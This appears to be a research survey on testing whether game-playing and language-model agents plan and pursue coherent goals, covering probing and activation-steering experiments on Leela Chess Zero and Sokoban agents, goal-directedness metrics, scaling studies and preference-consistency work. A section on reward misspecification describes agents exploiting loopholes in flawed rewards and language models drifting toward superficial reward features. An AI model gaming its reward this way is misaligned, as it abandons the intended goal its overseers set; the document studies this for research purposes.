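Here α sets the strength of the push. If w contains the weights of a linear probe, the push raises the probe's score w · h by α‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The probe's output therefore always moves in the intended direction, even if the change has no effect on the rest of the network. Testing whether the information matters requires measuring the agent's behaviour.

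Both methods can also change an agent's moves just by damaging the network. So the tester has to predict a particular change, such as the army attacking the southern base, and check that edits of the same size in random directions do not produce it.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves when its search is switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The team could therefore look for a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

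They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one clearly best move and a recorded best line of play. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. Simple pattern recognition can solve many such puzzles, so the team used a network much smaller than Leela, with 390,000 parameters, to filter those out. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was fairly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

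The researchers also used the small network to choose the altered positions. They tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept changes that made Leela rate the original best move much lower but hardly affected the small network's output. An obvious change, such as a new pawn attacking the key square, would have affected both networks and so would not have tested for look-ahead.

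Jenner and colleagues then patched one square at a time and measured the change in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the best first move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Even the square with the largest effect among 61 others in each puzzle, used as a control, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

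The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the square the team had altered, in the middle layers the third move's landing square, and near the end the first move's. The team traced part of this shift to one attention head, a component that passes information between squares. A single number in this head controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together.

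The team also trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The network seems to use information about what a particular piece would do after reaching a square, rather than only recognising that a square such as h4 is important in the current position. The most useful evidence for this comes from heads that follow the movements of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 29 heads that roughly follow a rook's moves, and others that do so for knights and bishops. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from passing information out of the rook's landing square, except to the square it came from. Across all three pieces, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of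 the puzzles used for this test. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

These results concern difficult positions that Leela solves. The effects were weaker in the 17 per cent of puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which they would call search. Their edits removed information about a future move without substituting information about a different move, so they show that Leela relies on the information but not that a new plan would produce a new move.

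In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) continued this work on the same version of the network and identified more attention heads involved in look-ahead.

### Finding a move and not playing it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tracked Leela's preferred move through the layers by feeding intermediate layers' activations directly into the part of the network that outputs moves, skipping the later layers. In one puzzle, the solution was a knight sacrifice leading to checkmate. At layer 9, the top move was a losing queen check, at 49 per cent. By layer 12, it was a rook move, at 52 per cent. From layer 13 onward, the knight sacrifice was the top move, and its final probability was 88 per cent.

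Sometimes an intermediate layer selected the right move, but the full network played a different one. The team call these cases "forgotten puzzles" and found them in every Leela network they tested. The network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the team's figures imply that about 450 of the rest were forgotten puzzles.

They then collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues and repeated the look-ahead tests. The effects were similar but somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network apparently still looked ahead in these positions but did not play the move it had found. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the positions, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent.

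Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They calculated a direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted layer 13's activations in the opposite direction. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, a much larger gain than random directions produced.

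The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the steering can't have worked only by recovering solutions that the network had already found. It probably made aggressive moves more likely overall, and the solutions to these puzzles are often aggressive. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

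Whether this preference for safety counts against coherence depends on its cause. A shard theorist would see a contextual heuristic, a habit that usually helps to win games and that prevails even when it throws away a win. But an agent that cared only about winning might also favour safe moves if its look-ahead were often wrong, because a failed sacrifice usually loses the game.

Sandmann and colleagues also compared the network's estimates of the chance of winning after different moves. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. However, they got these estimates by running the network again one move later, when the win may be easier to see. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. The caution is therefore a mistake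 in these positions, and training on them would have penalised it. But they think such positions probably never came up in training, and that the caution makes sense in those that did. The finding fits both a competing habit and a single goal pursued with a poor sense of when to trust a calculation.

It does show that a tester can't predict what an agent will do just by finding a plan and showing that it influences the output. A tester who knew only about Leela's look-ahead would have expected Leela to play the sacrifice.

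### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Chess networks like Leela learn from the results of a search that programmers wrote, but the Sokoban agents that researchers have studied most closely did not. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the original DRC agent in *An investigation of model-free planning*. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no model of how the puzzle responds to its moves and no procedure for trying moves out in advance.

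Guez and colleagues reasoned that a planning agent should benefit from extra time to compute. When they made the agent wait before its first move in a puzzle, it solved considerably more puzzles.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking time helped more in puzzles with longer solutions and in puzzles where the agent tends to act too soon. In puzzles of the second kind, the agent without extra time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six steps of thinking prevented the mistake. The amount of thinking the agent needed did not correlate with the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm, so the agent probably solves the puzzles differently.

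This kind of test measures only behaviour. If the agent does better after waiting, that suggests it plans, but a collection of habits that settle slowly into a consistent answer might also do better.

### Writing a different plan into memory

Bush and colleagues used their probes both to read the agent's future steps and box pushes from its memory and to change its plans. Each probe has 32 weights for each possible answer about a square: up, down, left, right or never. Adding the weights for "never" to the memory at a square should make the agent plan as if it would not go there again.

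The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. At every step, the researchers added "never" to the squares along the short option. Until the agent made its first move or push along the long option, they also marked that option's first square with the direction they wanted. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long option.

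| Layer of memory edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is a stronger test than removing information, because Bush and colleagues specified in advance what the agent would do instead. They marked only the beginning of the new route, so the agent had to work out the rest. When they decoded its memory after the edit, they found examples in which the planned path had changed along with the behaviour.

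The control for the agent's path is less reassuring than its average suggests. Results varied so much among the five sets of random weights that at least one set must have succeeded in well over half the levels, so disturbing the memory along the short path may sometimes be enough to make an agent avoid it. The box routes in layer 3 are cleaner evidence because random weights rarely worked there.

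When Bush and colleagues also left out the "never" edits, success rates dropped much less for box routes than for the agent's own path. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by ruling squares out, and plans box routes differently.

In another experiment, Bush and colleagues used edits to help the agent. They built 200 levels with one box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking time, but it solved the vast majority when given enough. The researchers then added to its memory either a step into the corridor or a push that moved the near box out of the way. With suitable edits, the agent could solve levels without thinking time. The edit seems to supply a conclusion that the agent would otherwise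 have needed more computation to reach.

How well each edit worked depended on the layer. In layer 2, adding the step into the corridor was highly successful, while adding the push did no better than random weights. In layer 3, adding the push worked much better than adding the step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and that in layer 3 it can still revise the box routes but no longer checks for conflicts.

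### How the agent builds and corrects a route

The decoded plans also show how a route develops. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and works on several at once. Sometimes it starts with a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one or assigns the box to a different target.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a Sokoban agent of this kind. The agent stores its future moves in particular grids of its memory, called path channels. Kernels connect these channels. They are small tables of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square, and they encode how each move changes a position. For example, if a path channel marks a push to the right on one square, a kernel can extend the route to the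 next square on the right.

Other kernels work backwards from the targets, so a route can grow from both ends until the parts meet. When a route runs into an obstacle, the network puts negative values there. The same kernels carry those values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. In search algorithms, this is called backtracking.

The agent's designers never gave it a model of Sokoban, but training produced part of one in the kernels. The weights contain a general rule for extending a route, which makes it harder to explain the steering results as unrelated habits. However, Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial.

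### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps and saved a series of checkpoints during the first 50 million. They had to train new probes for each checkpoint because the probes predict what the agent will do, which changes as it learns.

They measured three things at each checkpoint:

- how accurately the probes could read the agent's future route from its memory
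- how much the decoded route improved while the agent waited for five steps
- how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only when given those five steps.

The ability to represent a route appeared largely at the start of training. The representation apparently kept improving slowly, since the probes were still somewhat less accurate at 50 million steps than on the finished agent. The ability to improve a route while waiting also appeared early. Both this ability and probe accuracy correlated with how many additional levels the agent solved when given time, in all three layers of memory. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* likewise reports that the effect of thinking time depends on how long the agent has trained and how hard the level is.

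In this agent, at least, planning therefore coincides with a benefit from extra computation. But almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so two abilities can improve together without one causing the other. Probe accuracy is also a problematic measure, because an agent's wandering early in training is hard to predict from any source. The improvement while the agent waits is better evidence, because the puzzle stays the same.

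A tester could strengthen the case by repeating the steering experiment at every checkpoint. Suppose the probes could read routes at 5 million steps, but editing those routes did not affect the agent's moves until 15 million. The agent would have learned to represent its likely future before it learned to use that information. If the benefit from waiting also appeared at 15 million steps, it would be much easier to attribute to planning. Several training runs with different seeds would show whether the order was the same in each.

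### Planning is not yet a single goal

The Sokoban experiments provide good evidence of search towards a goal within one task. When Bush and colleagues blocked the short option, the agent usually still found another way to put every box on a target. They also give examples of the agent forming sensible plans in levels unlike those it had trained on, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared during play.

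They also found evidence of planning in an agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network. But they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban is unusually well suited to planning, because the agent sees everything, its actions have predictable results and each square affects mainly its neighbours. Jenner and colleagues similarly say that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

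None of these experiments tests strong coherence, because a Sokoban agent never has to weigh one aim against another. Shard theory also allows for planning. An agent could use the same route-finding mechanism to reach food in one situation and safety in another, without a fixed rule for trading one off against the other.

Testing for a single utility function would mean editing the agent's values as well as its plans. For example, an agent might be trained on both mazes and box puzzles, where a gem is always worth three coins. A tester could find a direction in the network that makes the agent value gems more, then push the network along it in mazes until the agent will give up five coins for a gem. If both tasks use the same internal value, the same push should also raise the rate to five in the puzzles. If the rate there stays at three, the agent has a separate value for each task, and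 the two matched only because both tasks had rewarded gems at the same rate.

The unedited agent could still be coherent given the second result, because two separate values that always agree produce the same choices as one. But the result would suggest that the agreement is fragile, since further training in mazes alone could change one value without changing the other.

### What a StarCraft or Dota agent would need

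Outsiders could run these experiments on DI-star, whose imitation model could serve as the equivalent of the small chess network. They could look for positions where a version trained further with reinforcement learning reliably makes a good long-term decision and the imitation model does not.

Creating pairs of positions is harder than in chess. Leela normally receives the seven previous positions along with the current one, and Jenner and colleagues found that changing this history sometimes altered its output greatly for no clear reason. They therefore retrained the network slightly to work without the history. That wouldn't work for an agent whose plans are supposed to be in its memory. A tester could instead return to a saved position about 20 seconds before a decision, add an enemy unit in one copy, and make the agent take the same actions in both. The two memories would then differ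 mainly because of the added unit, and the tester could patch one into the other.

The tester also has to know where in the network to look. In chess and Sokoban, researchers could match activations to squares. AlphaStar processes a list of units, so the tester may be able to patch the information about one unit at a time. The 4,096 numbers in OpenAI Five's LSTM have no such layout, so the tester would have to rely on directions found by probes.

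Timing also matters more because OpenAI Five acts about 450 times a minute, so an edit made once has to survive hundreds of updates to affect an attack a minute later. If the tester repeats the edit at every step, as Bush and colleagues did with "never", the agent may respond to the repeated edits without storing any plan. A better test would be to edit the memory once and check whether the new target persists. Giving the agent extra thinking time is also difficult, because the enemy keeps moving while the agent waits. The tester could freeze the game and show the agent the same observation repeatedly, but an agent that has never met a frozen game may behave strangely for that reason alone.

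A single redirected attack proves little, because the agent's choices and its opponent's are partly random. The tester would need to run hundreds of replays with the edit, without it, and with random edits of the same size. If the agent targets the southern base in 70 per cent of replays with the edit and 30 per cent without it, and random edits leave the figure near 30, the stored plan has a causal role. The tester should also check that the agent still gathers resources and builds its army normally, since a damaged agent might go south by accident.

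A variation on this experiment would come closer to testing coherence. In some replays, the tester could plant a plan to attack a base that offers as good a chance of winning as the original target, and in others, a plan to attack a base that is too well defended. An agent that judges plans by their chance of success should usually keep the good plan and abandon the bad one once it has enough information to tell them apart, while an agent that merely follows whatever target is in its memory would pursue both. Repeating the test early and late in matches, and on unfamiliar maps, would show whether the agent applies the same standard in each situation.

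## Separating growing coherence from growing skill

On most of the measures described so far, an agent that makes fewer mistakes scores as more coherent, whatever it is pursuing. MEG rises as a mouse gets better at finding cheese, and cycles become rarer as an agent gets better at reaching the object it wants. Agents also make fewer mistakes as they train longer or grow larger, so a tester who finds that later checkpoints score higher may have measured only skill. Error-incoherence can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can rise while total error falls.

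Suppose an agent always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but takes wrong turns and reaches the object it prefers only 70 per cent of the time. If the tester offers each pair once, the three results form a cycle with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

With more training, the agent reaches the preferred object 90 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives a cycle rate of 0.09. This is less than half the earlier rate, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

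To separate growing coherence from growing skill, a tester can compare agents of equal skill, divide an agent's performance by what its abilities allow, or change one feature of the agent or its training at a time. No published study has combined any of these methods with a measure of coherence on AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

### Comparing agents of equal skill

To study the effect of network size, the tester trains a small and a large network on the same game and pairs checkpoints that win equally often against a fixed set of opponents. For example, the small network after 100,000 training steps might match the large one after 30,000. If the large network's choices still fit a single utility function better, especially on unfamiliar maps, greater overall skill cannot be the reason. The tester should pick the pairs using one set of matches and check them on another, because the win rate that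 got a checkpoint chosen may have been due to luck.

Training time is harder to study this way, because the later of two checkpoints from one run is usually stronger. Making the stronger one act at random some of the time would equalise their results but ruin the comparison, because even a little randomness can cut MEG sharply, as it did in CliffWorld. A better test uses positions where the two checkpoints are equally likely to win after choosing the same option. If both win 60 per cent of matches after attacking and 40 per cent after retreating, they are equally good at carrying out either decision. If one attacks more often, the difference must lie in how they decide.

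The later checkpoint may still be better at judging which option will win. To control for this skill too, the tester needs to know what each checkpoint expects to happen, which requires looking inside the network.

### Dividing by what the agent could have done

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* treats goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given. The formula is

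GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R_agent is the agent's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from acting at random, and R_full is the score the agent would get by making full use of its abilities. A GD of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a GD of 1 means it makes full use of its abilities. A value above 1 means the tester has underestimated the agent's abilities.

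Everitt and colleagues gave language models simulated building blocks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, but its measurements of their heights are noisy. It may measure each block as often as it likes. To find R_full, the team first tested the model on estimating a single block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation 10,000 times:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
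2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's errors in the separate test.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest.
4. Record the true height of a tower made from them.

The average of the recorded heights is R_full. For R_random, the simulation stacks two blocks chosen at random.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks, which are 9, 8, 7 and 6 centimetres high. The best tower is 17 centimetres, and a random pair averages 15. Model X can estimate heights well enough to average 16.8 centimetres, but it measures carelessly during the task and averages 16.2. Model Y can estimate heights only well enough to average 16.0, and it averages 15.9.

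- Model X: (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67
- Model Y: (15.9 − 15) / (16.0 − 15) = 0.90

Y ranks above X because it makes fuller use of what it can do, even though X builds taller towers. Ranking them by tower height alone would have put X first.

### The Blocksworld results

In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four and five blocks and running each task 30 times.

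| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best but seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models were fully goal-directed |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower |
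| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash again seemed to fall slightly short |

No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but the two leaders did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers on its own, yet did no better than the other models on the full task, so the division gave them lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and their goal-directedness was not strongly related to their abilities.

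The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. Long conversations can also make models perform worse, so the team had the Gemini models work through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length alone does not explain the drop.

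*GDM paper*, a LessWrong post about the study, objects that the measure is already close to its ceiling. It reports scores above 95 per cent for Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 and above 70 per cent for GPT-4, which leaves little room to detect whether later models are more goal-directed. It also notes that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into subtasks and performance on the full task can be predicted from performance on those subtasks.

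The measure also assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a short subtask than on a long one. If it falls equally short of its ability on both, the tester underestimates what it can do and gives it too high a coherence score. The score concerns only the goal in the instructions, so it can also be too low. A model also trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring early because it trades accuracy against length at a fixed rate. It would get a low score despite being strongly coherent.

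### A version for game agents

Nobody can ask AlphaStar to do one part of its job in isolation, but a tester can adapt the formula by forcing each option from a saved position, as in the smaller version of MEG. R_full becomes the agent's win rate after its best option, and R_random its average win rate over all the options. In the earlier example, the agent won 60 per cent of matches after attacking, 50 after holding and 40 after retreating. If it attacks 67 per cent of the time, holds 24 and retreats 9, it wins 55.8 per cent overall, and

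GD = (55.8 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.58

Suppose a later checkpoint chooses among the three options exactly as before but plays better after each one, winning 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. It now wins 75.8 per cent overall, but its GD is still 0.58, as it should be, because only its execution has improved.

The tester should leave out positions where all the options have about the same win rate. If the best option's win rate is only one percentage point above the average, an error of half a point in the agent's win rate changes its GD by 0.5. Early checkpoints may have many such positions, because a very weak agent loses whichever option it chooses.

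### Changing one thing at a time

A tester who wants to know why coherence changes has to separate several causes that usually come together. Five are worth testing:

- **Parameters.** Keep the training data and settings the same and vary the size of the network. Larger networks often learn more from the same number of games, so the tester should compare sizes both after equal training and at equal skill.
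- **Training steps.** Keep every setting fixed for the whole run, which OpenAI did for only the first 13 days of Rerun.
- **Discount horizon.** Branch several runs from one checkpoint and give each a different γ, as Berner and colleagues did. Each branch's training rewards a different balance between early and late gains, so the tester has to judge each branch by its own γ.
- **Variety of environments.** Spread the same number of matches over one map, ten maps or a hundred, then test every agent on maps that none of them has seen.
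- **Search during play.** Let the same network examine one position per move, then 16, then 256. This needs no retraining, but part of any gain belongs to the search procedure and not to the network.

The tester needs nine kinds of agent, one with the standard settings and two with alternative settings for each of the four training factors. Five seeds of each make 45 training runs, which is realistic for Sokoban but expensive for StarCraft. The design can also miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, a longer horizon might make a large network more coherent but do nothing for one too small to plan that far ahead. To detect this, the tester would need to vary both at once.

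Researchers have varied most of these factors, but usually to measure performance or, as in the CoinRun experiments, the pursuit of one particular goal. No published experiment seems to have varied the discount horizon and measured coherence.

### Board-game agents of different sizes

AlphaZero is the most thoroughly studied case of scale in game-playing agents. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero networks to play Hex on boards of several sizes. The best performance achievable with a fixed amount of computation fell predictably as the board grew, and results from small boards predicted those on larger ones. Jones measured only competence but published the models, so others could test the same networks for coherence.

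Neumann and Gros (2022) did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained each network until it stopped improving and found that its playing strength s grew as a power of its number of parameters N:

s ∝ N^α

This study, too, measured competence, in the form of playing strength. An agent of strength s₁ beats one of strength s₂ with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Strength is proportional to network size raised to the power α. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant, so making the network ten times larger adds 400α points. If α were 0.5, that would be 200 points, enough to win about 76 per cent of games against the smaller network. Larger networks also needed less data to reach a given strength.

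Neumann and Gros later extended the work to Checkers and the African board game Oware in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Larger networks were not always stronger, however, as ratings rose with size up to a point and then fell. The best Oware networks still had room to improve, since networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros trace the decline to how often each position comes up. Their agents learned common positions better than rare ones. In Connect Four, the common positions are openings, because games quickly diverge. In Oware and Checkers, some endings are common too, because players remove pieces until few remain and many games end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks evaluated endings more accurately than smaller networks did, but openings less accurately. During training, the largest network's errors on openings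 first shrank, then grew again. All the agents searched 300 steps per move, which is usually enough to find the right move in a simple ending without help from the network. The large networks' improvement on endings therefore hardly helped their play, and it came at the expense of accuracy on openings, which mattered more.

The explanation is tentative, particularly for Checkers, where the effect of the endings is harder to see. The study measured ratings and errors in predicting the winner, so it is also about competence. But the decline would be useful in a test of coherence. There should be a small and a large Oware network, one on each side of the peak, that were trained in the same way and have the same rating. If the two were also equally strong with search switched off, and the larger one was more coherent in that condition, better play could not explain the difference.

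### Very deep networks

Reinforcement-learning agents usually have networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used as many as 1,024. The agents controlled simulated bodies and objects, and received no rewards or demonstrations. They explored by themselves and learned to maximize their chance of reaching whatever goal they were given. Greater depth improved performance by 2 to 50 times, depending on the task, and produced new kinds of behaviour.

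This measures how well an agent reaches goals, which is easy to mistake for coherence. An agent that succeeds twice as often may pursue the same goals as before with better control of its legs. Each command also gives a goal-reaching agent a new goal, so a single ranking of places can describe the agent only if it takes the command into account. A tester could check for coherence by giving the agent a command, pushing it off course, and seeing whether it resumes the same goal or does something easier from its new position. Comparing shallow and deep networks on pushes that both can physically recover from would separate persistence in pursuing a goal from control of the body.

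### Sudden shifts under flawed rewards

More skill can change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments whose reward functions failed to capture what the designers wanted. They varied the size of the network, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the intended one. In some cases, agents that passed a certain level of ability switched to a different kind of behaviour, which made the intended reward fall sharply.

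An agent can make such a jump without acquiring a new goal. Suppose it always maximises the flawed reward, and an honest strategy always earns 10 points of both the flawed and the intended reward. Exploiting a loophole earns 20 points of the flawed reward and −5 of the intended one if it works, and nothing if it fails. An agent that can make the loophole work 45 per cent of the time expects 9 flawed points from it and stays honest. At 55 per cent it expects 11 and switches, and its average intended reward drops from 10 to −2.75.

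Pan and colleagues measured the two rewards, not coherence, but their design suggests a good way to test for it. The tester fits a utility function to checkpoints from before the jump, measures how often each later checkpoint could exploit the loophole, and predicts when the agent should switch. If the prediction is right, one goal explains the behaviour both before and after the switch. If the agent switches much too early or too late, or exploits the loophole in some situations and ignores equally good chances in others, it is more likely to be following contextual heuristics.

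This problem is now well known in language models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score from a flawed reward goes with real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate the score later, as the model moves towards unusual outputs. A tester comparing checkpoints should therefore check separately how well the training reward and the intended goal fit the agent's behaviour, since an agent can pursue the reward more closely as it abandons the goal.

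### More consistent preferences in larger language models

The best-known claim that coherence grows with scale concerns language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They fitted each model's answers with a utility function in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The model prefers x to y with probability

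P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If x's average is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

As models became more capable, their preferences grew more decisive and the fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, and found that in more capable models the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is the central property in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

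These results are closer to what DragonGod asked for than anything in the studies of game agents, because they compare a single utility function with choices across many subjects. But the team ranked the models by accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, so the trend is a correlation between coherence and skill. A weak model that misreads some outcomes will choose inconsistently even if its preferences are stable. The cycle test also sampled from each model's choice probabilities, so greater decisiveness alone would make cycles rarer, as with the agent that took wrong turns. Repeating every pair, as in the cycle test for game agents, would separate greater decisiveness from greater coherence.

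The order of the options causes a similar problem. The team asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. If larger models choose by position less often, they will appear to have formed more preferences.

### What happens when choices have consequences

The choices in *Utility Engineering* were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. The models picked between short and long versions of a task, between questions to answer and between pieces of professional work. More capable models again had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. The team estimated the effect of option order separately, and it was large in several models. The trend therefore doesn't depend on hypothetical questions, but the study still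 compares models of different skill.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether consistent preferences affect anything beyond the choices themselves. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer compared the entries.

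The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have done better. Their work also got worse when the money would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the sponsor altogether. A model may have learned to do its best for the user whatever the prize, in which case the result is weak evidence about what it values. But if one utility function that included their reported ranking governed everything these models did, they should have put at least some extra effort into winning a better outcome. The experiment is evidence against strong coherence in models whose stated choices look highly coherent.

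Two other studies give reason not to rely on stated rankings. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for numbers, such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. This is weak evidence about the models' own preferences, because they were judging someone else's, but it shows that a model can rank things well and still be inconsistent about amounts. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

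### Long tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026 its chart included a model at 16 hours or more, a range where METR considers its current tasks too short to give reliable figures.

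A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measures competence rather than coherence. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. It will complete a 138-minute task half the time, because 0.995¹³⁸ is about 0.5. If the chance falls to 0.25 per cent, the horizon doubles to 277 minutes. Better habits could reduce the error rate as easily as a steadier goal could. The tasks also come with instructions that specify the goal, so success on them cannot show what a model would pursue in situations its instructions don't cover.

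### Telling mistaken beliefs from missing goals

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows how much difference it can make to judge an agent by its own beliefs. In the study, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. The share of its moves that were among the best available fell from 97.3 per cent in 7-by-7 grids to 78.7 per cent in 15-by-15 grids. Judged by behaviour alone, the model seems less goal-directed in larger grids.

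The probes, however, suggest that many of the failures may have come from wrong beliefs. They decoded from the model's internal state where it seemed to place itself and the goal, and the researchers worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's bad moves would have been good if the map had been right. Some of these moves must fit the map by luck, though, because in an open grid two of the four moves are often equally good, and a goal misplaced in almost any direction will make some bad moves look good. Repeating the calculation with the goal moved at random by the same distance would show how many.

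Other mistakes looked more like habits. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its bad moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that instructions do not always override this. In a first attempt to change the model's moves by patching its activations, they succeeded only when they altered every layer at once, so it is still unclear how much the decoded map guides the moves.

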